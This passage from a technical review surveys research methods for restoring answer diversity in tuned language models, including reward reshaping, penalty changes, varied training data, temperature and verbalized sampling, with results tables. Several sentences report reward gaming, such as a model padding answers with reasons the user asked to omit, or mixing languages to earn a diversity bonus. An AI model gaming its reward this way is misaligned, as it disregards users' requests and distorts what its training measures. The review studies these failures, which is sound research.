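The threshold matters a great deal because MARA treats every answer above it as equally good. If the reward model overrates a strange text enough for it to pass the threshold, the KL penalty no longer holds that text back, so MARA amplifies the reward model's mistakes about rare answers. Suppose the tokens in a 300-token answer are on average about 60% as probable as the anchor's. The difference in log-probability is then about 150, so with $\beta=0.01$ the bonus is 1.5, which is more than the difference between a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one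 scored 0.

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, both of which earned full reward. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the model had preferred from the start. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often and followed the required format just as well.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests with a reward model, using an upper percentile of each batch's rewards as the threshold. A different reward model judged quality on new prompts. The last column counts answers that differ in function, and RLOO is another reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each output with the rest of its group:

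| Training | Quality | N-gram diversity (EAD) | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and the variety of wording, but it did not restore the embedding diversity that training had removed. This may be because MARA equalises whole texts, so a model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same idea. Each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version differs from GRPO by much more than the noise.

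### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem of wording by counting outcomes, such as the end point that a route reaches. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group:

$$\tilde r(o)=\frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\epsilon)}.$$

Here $\hat p(o)$ is the share of outcome $o$, and the floor $\epsilon$ prevents very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards. Suppose a group of ten answers contains nine As and one B, all with a reward of 1. With a floor of 0.1 or less, each A now earns 1/0.9 = 1.11 and the B earns 10. The average is 2, so GRPO makes A less probable and B more probable. When As and Bs each make up half of the group, every answer earns 2 and the reward no longer favors either outcome.

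If the rewards differ, each answer's share of the outputs settles in proportion to its reward. With the similarity rewards of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.48 from the lighthouse example, and no KL penalty, the model would give A 37% of the time, B 39% and C 23%. These shares differ from the target of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the model still gives all three answers instead of always giving B. Proportional shares can also keep too many bad answers. If one good answer has a reward of 1 and 100 poor ones have rewards of 0.05 each, the good one makes up only a sixth of the outputs.

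In the grid world with 35 routes to one end point and seven to the other, the model trained with scaled rewards kept reaching both end points about equally often, but it settled on a few routes to each. Similarly, a language model writing stories would keep both plots but tell each in only a few ways.

The researchers also used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same observations and a program can list them all. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that appeared in each trained model's samples. FlowRL is another method designed to spread probability in proportion to reward.

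| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the tasks suit the method because a program can tell when two hypotheses are the same. On the causal graphs, recovery ranged from 26% to 44% across groups of 16 to 64 answers and different floors. It was always above GRPO's but showed no steady trend. With groups of four answers, recovery was only 17.6%.

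This correction is harder to apply to stories, since 16 sampled stories will all differ word for word. Each then has a share of 1/16, so all the rewards grow by the same factor and the correction has no effect. Developers would need a classifier to decide which stories count as the same outcome. Sinha and colleagues add that frequency estimates become noisy when there are many outcomes, and that the method doesn't directly apply to algorithms that learn a separate estimate of each state's value.

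Both research groups also tested their methods on drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and simulations score them. Both used the usual method, REINVENT, as the baseline, but its results differ so much between the studies that the gains over it aren't comparable. On a task called ALL-AMIDE, with a reward threshold of 0.80, GX-Chen and colleagues report 5,433 good molecules for REINVENT and 5,635 for MARA. Sinha and colleagues report one for REINVENT and 1,478 for their method. A different limit on the number of evaluations can't explain the gap between the REINVENT results, because REINVENT found its first 100 good molecules after about 1,400 evaluations in GX-Chen's study and had not found 100 after 5,000 in Sinha's.

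### Training towards stated proportions

If developers know how often each kind of answer should appear, they can reward the model for approaching those proportions instead of equal ones. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) sorts each group of sampled answers into categories and compares each category's share $P(z)$ with its target $P^*(z)$. It derives the reward from a measure of the distance between the two distributions. The simplest version of the reward is $P^*(z)-P(z)$.

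Suppose the target is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and a group of 20 answers contains 16 As, three Bs and one C. Four distance measures give these rewards:

| Distance | Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | $P^*-P$ | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Forward KL | $P^*/P-1$ | −0.38 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Reverse KL | $\log P^*-\log P$ | −0.47 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\log\frac{P^*+P}{2P}$ | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

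B and C are both 15 percentage points short, so the squared difference rewards them equally. The other three reward C more, because it has a quarter of its target share while B has half.

In the main experiments, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. They first used SFT so that all five languages would appear in the model's answers. They then trained it on a weighted sum of correctness and the distribution reward, with a weight of 55% to 90% on correctness. When they rewarded only correctness, the model concentrated on Chinese for school mathematics, Spanish for competition mathematics and Python for code.

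With the distribution reward, the split among the languages was close to equal on both sets of mathematics problems. The median Jensen–Shannon divergence was below 0.008, where 0 is a perfect match and 0.69 is the maximum. A harder target gave two languages no share and the other three a third each. On this target, reverse KL reached a divergence of 0.006 for code, compared with 0.095 for the squared difference.

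| Task | Correct answers, correctness reward only | Correct answers, with distribution reward |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| Programming (CodeContests) | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

The ranges cover medians for the four distances and both targets. Part of the loss of 1 to 9 percentage points is expected because the targets moved answers away from the languages in which the model was strongest. The researchers could not separate this effect from changes in accuracy within each language because the model selected the language for each problem.

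The categories must also exist in advance, which is the harder condition to meet for open-ended requests such as stories, where there is no list of possible plots. A separate experiment used requests such as "Name one of the five oceans", where every valid answer was equally acceptable and the target was for each to appear equally often. On new topics, about 1% to 2% of answers were invalid when the prompt listed the options. Without the list, 11% to 19% were invalid, and the average divergence from the target rose from 0.065 to 0.173. The model had learned to spread its answers more reliably than it had learned which answers were valid.

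A rare category can also disappear permanently. If C has fallen to 1% of outputs, a group of 16 contains no C about 85% of the time, and the algorithm can't reward an answer that the model hasn't given. If all 16 are A, they earn the same distribution reward, and GRPO subtracts the group average, so the reward has no effect. In some runs, a category with a positive target fell below 2% of outputs. All the experiments used the same target for every prompt within a run, but the right proportions differ between contested questions.

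### Spread among numerical answers

Numbers don't need categories, because the distance between two predictions is just their difference. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, used this to train models that predict quantities such as a program's running time. The model makes $K$ predictions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ for the same input, and the group earns

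$$R=-\frac1K\sum_k|p_k-y|+\frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k,l}|p_k-p_l|,$$

where $y$ is the measured value. This is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) with its sign reversed. It is also half the energy score for single numbers, so it needs only one reference per prompt.

The method rewards each prediction by how much the group's score falls when that prediction is removed. For predictions of 3, 4 and 8 and a true value of 5, the group scores −0.89. Without 3 it scores −1, and without either 4 or 8 it scores −1.25. The rewards are therefore 0.11 for the 3 and 0.36 for each of the others. CRPS rewards the 8 as much as the 4 because the 8 is the only prediction above the true value, whereas a reward based on squared error would rank the 8 last.

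The second sum includes each prediction's zero distance from itself, so with the 12 predictions that Park and colleagues used, the spread term is on average 11/12 of its proper size. This makes the optimum slightly too narrow. Dividing the sum by $2K(K-1)$ instead would correct this.

On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, training with CRPS gave a rank correlation of 0.66 with measured running times, compared with 0.61 for SFT and 0.60 for a squared-error reward. Each method also produced intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the same recalibration for each method, the actual share differed from 90% by 3 percentage points with CRPS, 15 with SFT and 42 with squared error, averaged over five datasets.

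Increasing the spread alone did not have this effect. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward gave a correlation of 0.59, and adding an entropy bonus gave 0.52. The results show that a proper score can prevent a reward from greatly narrowing the spread of predictions. But each input in these five datasets has one measured value, so a good spread represents uncertainty about a single right answer. To use the same idea for stories, developers would need a measure of distance between texts that meets the conditions for a kernel or energy score.

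### Paying for differences within a group

The remaining reward methods sample several answers to a prompt and favour good ones that differ from the rest, without needing a target distribution or a list of outcomes. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes which pairs go into DPO but keeps the same loss. It sets reward thresholds for good and bad answers, then uses the most unusual good answer as the chosen one and the most typical bad answer as the rejected one. Suppose three of the stories in a group are good, two with plot A and one with plot C, and the A stories have slightly higher rewards. This method chooses the C story, whereas picking the answer with the highest reward would choose an A story.

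*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which puts the difference between answers into the reward instead. It multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, according to a classifier trained on human judgements. For the group A, A, B and C, this share is 2/3 for each A and 1 for B and C. If each A story has a quality score of 0.9 and B has 0.7, each A story earns 0.6 and B earns 0.7. The researchers multiplied the two scores because the one with the larger scale could dominate a sum.

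They trained Llama models on 10,000 user prompts, with eight answers per prompt, and had other language models judge quality. These are the results for the model with 8 billion parameters, where the last column gives the average number of answers with different meanings on a benchmark called NoveltyBench:

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing (Elo) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
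| None beyond the original tuning | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 43.5% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO with more reward for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

On the 70-billion-parameter model, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 2.31, while DARLING raised it to 4.26. DARLING also had the higher win rate, 80.4% compared with 73.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that quality improved because more varied attempts helped the model find better answers during training.

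Their own example shows how such a reward might go wrong. A user asks for just one suggestion of where to look first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with several lines of reasons. The researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ. A model can therefore earn credit for variety by adding explanations the user asked it to leave out.

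The group size also limits how much variety the reward can encourage. Once all eight answers differ, every factor is 1 and only quality affects the reward, so it can't distinguish a model with eight plots from one with 800. When some answers repeat, the reward pushes the model to produce equally good plots equally often, regardless of how often people choose each one.

### What keeps strange answers from winning

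If the bonus for difference is too strong, a model can earn it with odd or irrelevant answers. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows this in character role-play. Its method, PPR-GDE, splits the sampled answers into pairs and has a language model judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. An answer gets a positive reward if it wins both times and a negative one if it loses both times. The method excludes inconsistent verdicts from training. It then adds a bonus based on how far the answer's embedding lies from the average of its subgroup.

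For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers rated how well answers fitted the character's style and how good they were as answers to general questions. They measured variety by sorting answers into clusters of similar meaning:

| Training | Character style | General answers | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original tuning | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
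| PPR-GDE without the diversity bonus | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| PPR-GDE with a single score instead of paired comparisons | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

The full method kept somewhat more variety than GRPO, but less than the model had before training. Replacing the paired comparisons with a single score produced far more clusters but much worse characters, because the bonus overwhelmed the quality signal. This version would have ranked best on the diversity figures alone.

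Distance from the average also misses some duplicates. If a subgroup contains three copies of story A and two of story B, both copies of B lie far from the average and earn the full bonus. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) avoids this by measuring the distance to the most similar other answer, which is zero for every duplicate. Its method, MoDA, also pays the bonus only for answers that pass a quality threshold:

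$$r_i=\lambda_q\,r_{\text{quality}}(y_i)+\lambda_d\,g(y_i)\min_{j\ne i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}+\text{penalties}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the answer's embedding, and $g$ is 1 if the answer's quality reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold for each prompt, the method scores five answers from the starting model, takes the lowest score and adds a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. The penalties apply to answers that are too long, are in the wrong language or reveal the training instructions. Without the language penalty, some models learned to mix languages, which makes embeddings differ without adding new ideas.

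MoDA adds the instruction "You are role 1" and so on up to role 6, and trains the model to answer differently in each role. Leaving out the instruction gives the model's standard behaviour, so a factual question needn't produce six different answers. The paper compares it with new training runs of the earlier methods on Qwen3-8B, without reasoning before the answer. Accuracy is the average over seven general tests. PreScience asks for the title and abstract of a plausible future research paper:

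| Training | Accuracy | Embedding distance, four benchmarks | PreScience distance | PreScience quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original tuning | 62.9% | 0.164 | 0.155 | 4.25 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 66.2% | 0.271 | 0.233 | 3.96 |
| DARLING, original kind of prompts | 62.7% | 0.229 | 0.192 | 4.03 |
| DARLING, same prompts as MoDA | 57.9% | 0.312 | 0.541 | 2.33 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 0.419 | 0.176 | 3.96 |

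When trained on MoDA's prompts, DARLING lost far more quality than in Li and colleagues' experiments, and its most varied research abstracts were also the worst. The test favoured MoDA because every model received the role instructions but only MoDA had trained with them. About 8.7 points of MoDA's 10.3-point gain in accuracy came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

The threshold mattered. Rewarding only difference produced the most varied answers, but accuracy with the role instructions collapsed. In a weighted sum of quality and difference, a weight of 1 on difference added little variety, while weights of 10 and 100 added much more but lowered accuracy.

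A quality threshold doesn't always prevent quality from falling. When the Qwen model reasoned before answering, MoDA raised the average distance on a set of open-ended user requests from 0.136 to 0.909, so answers to the same request were almost unrelated. The quality figure for those requests is the model's accuracy on the seven general tests, which doesn't measure the quality of the answers themselves. NoveltyBench has its own quality score, which fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

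Embedding distance can also miss a repeated pattern. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of the best, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model, answering in six roles, named that book, *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These answers were more varied, but four of the six titles contain "night".

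MoDA's figures measure variety across six different instructions, not among independent answers to one prompt. People who each ask once without a role get the standard behaviour, so the developer would have to assign roles at random for them to get different answers.

### Changing the penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) left the reward alone and changed the KL penalty. *Forty Shades of Blue* summarises their method, Soft Preference Learning, as separating entropy from that penalty. The KL term contains two parts, because

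$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=-H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_0(y)],$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's answers. One part rewards spread and the other rewards answers that the starting model finds likely. The usual penalty gives both the weight $\beta$. With a weight of $\eta$ on spread and $\kappa$ on likelihood, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\kappa/\eta}\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\eta\big).$$

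If two equally good answers start at 90% and 10%, setting $\eta$ to twice $\kappa$ changes their shares to 75% and 25%, which is a milder correction than MARA's.

It can also offset the raters' typicality bias. A bias that adds $\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$ to the reward changes the exponent to $(\kappa+\alpha)/\eta$. Setting $\eta=\kappa+\alpha$ brings the exponent back to 1, so equally good answers return to their starting proportions. Developers would have to know $\alpha$ to do this exactly.

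A larger weight on spread also weakens the preference for better answers. At $\eta=0.1$, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times as likely, but at $\eta=0.2$ only about 150 times. Long texts have far more possible bad answers than good ones, so the combined share of bad answers can grow quickly as $\eta$ increases.

Others replace the KL term with a different measure of distance. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that researchers have neglected this option. They want to prevent a common result of training on checkable rewards, in which a model's first attempt improves but its chance of finding a correct answer in several attempts falls. They consider f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL and has the form

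$$\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)$$

for a convex function $f$.

No penalty in this family can equalise the two answers' probabilities by itself. At the optimum, $r(y)-\beta f'(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))$ has the same value for every answer with positive probability. If $f$ is strictly convex, two such answers with the same reward therefore keep their starting probability ratio, again 9 to 1. The choice of $f$ does affect how severely training punishes a small difference in reward, and it can affect the path training takes. For example, a forward KL penalty grows without limit as the trained model's probability of an answer that the starting model can produce approaches zero.

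*SAGE* (2026) reviews methods that remove the KL penalty, weaken it gradually or replace it. These methods can improve the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, but they often make training unstable. Some models then exploit flaws in the reward or become less accurate on the first attempt.

### An entropy bonus in SFT

When data are plentiful, the SFT loss already has the right optimum, so correcting it is useful mainly when the model would otherwise memorise. Suppose A is the only reference for a prompt and the model could also answer B or C. If developers subtract half the entropy of the model's answers from the loss, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model answers A 84% of the time and B and C 8% each, instead of A every time.

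The same bonus does harm when there are enough references to learn the target. The model would give A 44% of the time, B 31% and C 24%, instead of 50%, 30% and 20%, because the loss is no longer strictly proper. In a real model, the bonus also raises the probability of every unlikely token, including those that would make a sentence wrong. Developers should reduce the bonus as the number of references grows, and check the quality of sampled answers as well as their variety.

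## Can more varied data or different prompts restore variety?

Developers can also change the training examples without changing the loss or the reward. People using a finished model can instead raise the sampling temperature or reword their prompts. Training on new data can change what the model tends to write, but a prompt can only draw on what remains in the weights after training.

### More samples from the same model

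The cheapest way to get several answers per prompt is to sample them from one model. Suppose that model gives A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. Taking more samples reflects these shares more precisely, but a model trained on them still learns to give A 90% of the time, regardless of how often people would. Preference data have the same problem. About 96% of sets of four samples contain no C, so raters who would have preferred C rarely get to choose it.

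*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem for answers that express different values. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about 60 everyday requests to a chatbot. For each request, participants chose between a default answer from Llama and three answers selected to differ in values, such as tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, they almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of values in the models' answers covered only 41% of participants.

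When the researchers drew four independent answers from a model, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases, on average. When they asked for all four in a single reply, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. For "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, it rose from 30% to 53%. If every independent answer had the same chance of expressing traditional values, it would take about 23 of them to reach 60%. It would take more if the chance varied between requests, because extra answers rarely help on requests where the chance is close to zero.

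The researchers also tested whether models could learn these values from preference data. A judge based on GPT-4o chose the answers that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. When the candidates were independent samples, the trained models beat the original only about half the time. Sampling from 21 models instead of one helped little because they all leaned the same way. When a single Llama model wrote varied candidates together, models trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO beat the original about 70% to 90% of the time. However, each run taught only one value, and the same judge labelled the data and scored the results. The experiment shows that varied candidates let a model learn a neglected preference, but it doesn't show that the model will then offer several views.

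Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this way of writing candidates to build *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can estimate how opinion divides on each one. Training with a single reward model would still lose that division, because the reward model would merge the judgements into one score.

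### Training on many answers from many people

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) applied SFT to data chosen for its variety. The data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers, poems in a given form and random numbers. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by several answers in random order, and only the answers count towards the loss. The model has to predict the first answer from the description alone, which teaches it the spread of answers in the data. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones, which may reveal, for example, one person's opinions. Training used each of the 38,800 sequences only once, which limits memorising.

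They started from the base versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and compared the results with those base models and with the developers' own instruct models. On 22 tasks with checkable answers, each model wrote 100 outputs per task, and the researchers counted the different valid ones. On seven other datasets, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution. These are averages over the three models:

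| Model | Valid outputs, description only | Valid outputs, three examples added | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Instruct | 11.7 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the instruct model | 33.4 | 45.2 | 0.069 |
| Loss on the first answer only | 37.9 | 44.0 | 0.067 |
| 3,900 sequences of varied data | 21.8 | 40.8 | 0.086 |
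| 3,900 sequences testing knowledge and skills | 12.7 | 39.5 | 0.111 |

The last two rows differ only in the kind of task, so comparing them isolates the effect of the data. With the same number of sequences, training on the varied data produced a larger number of distinct valid answers and a closer match to the target. The instruct models also regained variety after this training, so their earlier tuning had not narrowed them permanently.

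Training on several answers in one sequence helped mainly when the prompt contained examples. When the prompt contained only a description, the models did just as well if only the first answer counted towards the loss, as in ordinary SFT.

Although the tuned models gained variety, they performed worse than the instruct models on general tests of ability, and about as well as the base models. People judged the Gemma version's answers to two sets of 100 open-ended requests. On one set, it gave significantly more distinct usable answers than either comparison model. On the other, it did no better than the base model, and Sorensen and colleagues note that it often ignored requirements such as "In five words".

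Using more teacher models might also help. Karouzos and colleagues recommend this after studying Olmo 3, but they leave a direct test to future work.

### Why a higher temperature isn't enough

A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the temperature $T$ determines how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_i\;\propto\;e^{z_i/T}.$$

If answers A and B are single tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at $T=1$, raising the temperature to 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. Raising the temperature can therefore correct a mild narrowing, but the gap between two answers in a tuned model can be far larger.

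Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. The logit of A was 14.75 higher than that of B, which means that B would appear about once in 2.5 million answers. At a temperature of 2, the highest setting available to them, it would appear once in 1,600. To restore the 30% share, the temperature would have to be

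$$T=\frac{14.75}{\log(0.7/0.3)}\approx17.$$

Such a temperature also makes every other token much more likely. Suppose there are 50,000 other tokens, each with a logit 20 below that of A. At $T=1$, they together appear about once in 10,000 outputs. At $T=17$, A and B together appear less than once in 10,000 outputs. Discarding the unlikely tokens before raising the temperature would prevent this, but it would also discard B.

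Temperature acts on individual tokens rather than whole plots or opinions, so in longer texts, raising it may make the wording incoherent before the content changes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found no consistent increase in the range of values when they raised the temperature from 0 to 1. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that outputs stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures, and they attribute part of the narrowing to the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

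### Verbalized sampling

A user can instead ask for several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a prompt that requests five responses, each with a numerical probability. The prompt tells the model to sample either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10. A program can then draw one response according to the stated probabilities. If the list gives the three lighthouse stories probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, readers will receive them in roughly those proportions over many draws.

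The method is based on the idea that a narrowed model still gives the most typical response to each prompt, but which response is typical depends on the prompt. A request for one story typically gets a familiar story, while a request for five stories with probabilities typically gets a list of different ones.

To test this, Zhang, Yu and colleagues generated 30 poems, stories or jokes per prompt, five at a time. The average embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with separate requests. They also asked people to rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

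| Task | Separate requests | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain in variety for jokes but almost none for stories, where the improvement came from adding probabilities. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

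In one test, the models played people being persuaded to donate to a charity, and the researchers compared the amounts with those that real participants had given. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 matched a smaller Llama model that the researchers had trained on the human conversations.

Verbalized sampling can also improve training data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, then trained three smaller models on the questions and worked solutions. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% before training, 30.6% after training on questions from separate requests, and 36.1% after training on questions from verbalized sampling. Training on questions from one model can therefore lower accuracy if they are too alike.

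A model can produce a varied list but give every user the same one. If it returned the same five stories to everyone, a thousand users who each drew one would end up with only five different stories. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' tests partly account for this because they combined six lists per prompt.

A program that keeps track of earlier outputs can reduce this repetition. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with placeholders for the characters' names, and then list several sets of names with probabilities. Drawing from these lists reduced the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. Counting the names already used and favouring new ones increased the reduction to 95%. Banning the most common names did not solve the problem, because other names became common instead. The method works for names because a program can count and replace them without changing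 the plot.

### Models can describe distributions that they can't sample from

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose each of the numbers 1 to 5 equally often, but it gave the same number in 94.3% of 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. The size of the problem depends on the model. GPT-5.4 gave its most common number between 1 and 5 in 46% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time when asked for a number up to 100.

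The researchers then tried ten prompts with GPT-4o on five target distributions and measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and each target. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, and their average distances ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The other two asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list of examples or as probabilities, and both averaged 0.03.

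One of the failed prompts gave GPT-4o a correct sampling procedure: write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it is below 0.7 and B otherwise. Every number it wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. The items also came in almost the same order across ten lists for the same target, so a user who always took the first item would keep getting the same answer. The random draw has to come from outside the model. *Forty Shades of Blue* mentions another method, String Seed of Thought, that injects random strings as a source of randomness.

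These artificial targets are easy to describe because the model only has to repeat the proportions stated in the prompt. Survey questions are a better test. For 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer as each of 100 people with different demographic profiles. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones. Asking for the distribution of public opinion in a single call reduced the distance to 0.22, and verbalized sampling did about as well, at 0.23. An error of 0.22 is still considerable, since it means more than a fifth of the probability is on the wrong answers.

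A description can't replace individual answers when each simulated person has to respond. For such cases, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between calls, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. On open-ended survey questions, paraphrasing the prompt also made four smaller models' answers more varied on average, while changing spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

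### What a list can't recover

The success of these prompts is consistent with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the narrowing lies in the weights, because the same weights can produce a narrow response to one request and a varied response to another. Jang and colleagues confirmed that the weights matter by mixing those of the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 while keeping the prompt the same. The average distance from the target was 0.20 with the base weights, 0.29 with an equal mixture and 0.46 with the instruct weights. Listing answers draws on alternatives that the model can still produce, but leaves its tendency toward narrow responses in place.

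Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling restored only part of the variety lost in Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers published its intermediate versions. After DPO, the model's poems had 24% of the base model's embedding diversity when requested separately and 67% with verbalized sampling. The comparison doesn't filter for quality, so the base model's extra diversity may come partly from poems that nobody would want.

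*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) gives clearer evidence that prompting misses some acceptable answers that changing the weights can produce. Its method restores some of the base model's layers in the tuned model. On questions with many correct answers, the restored models gave more varied answers than the tuned ones even when both received the same verbalized sampling prompt, and nearly all their answers were still correct. The result held for three model families.

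*CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested another edit to the weights, with mixed results. On a word-association task, the edit lowered the combined share of each model's ten most common words by 10.2 percentage points, from an average of 25.5%. In longer responses, it reduced repetition within a model by only 2.4% to 5.5%.

Combining answers from several models adds only a little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 18 models each answer 1,000 user requests 50 times. They added up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divided by the highest possible total. The best single model scored 23.8%, and taking half the answers from each of the two best models scored 25.6%. Choosing the best model for each request with hindsight would have scored 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model missed most of this gain, scoring 26.3% on new requests.

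## Which remedies suit open-ended goals such as values, character and creative work?

More variety is useful only in the parts of an answer that should vary. Someone who asks twice for a lighthouse story wants two different plots, but the safe dose of a medicine should be the same each time they ask, though the wording can change.

Facts, firm safety limits and the values a developer says its model holds should stay constant across answers. Wording and examples may vary, but little is lost if they don't. Stories and ideas should vary from one answer to the next. On contested questions, the range of views matters too, but a single answer can present that range.

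Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sorted requests into eight kinds and specified what would count as a meaningful difference between two answers to each:

| Kind of request | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
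| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution |
| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, genre, tone and other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view or suggestion |

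The number of divisors of 196 is always nine, but one answer can list them and another can work from the prime factors.

To check these definitions, 11 people judged whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, and another 11 judged the same pairs using the definitions. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Three language models given the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the first group, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. The models' advantage was smallest for creative writing, where variety matters most. There they reached 0.67 to 0.87, and embedding distance reached 0.79. People also agreed with one another least about creative writing.

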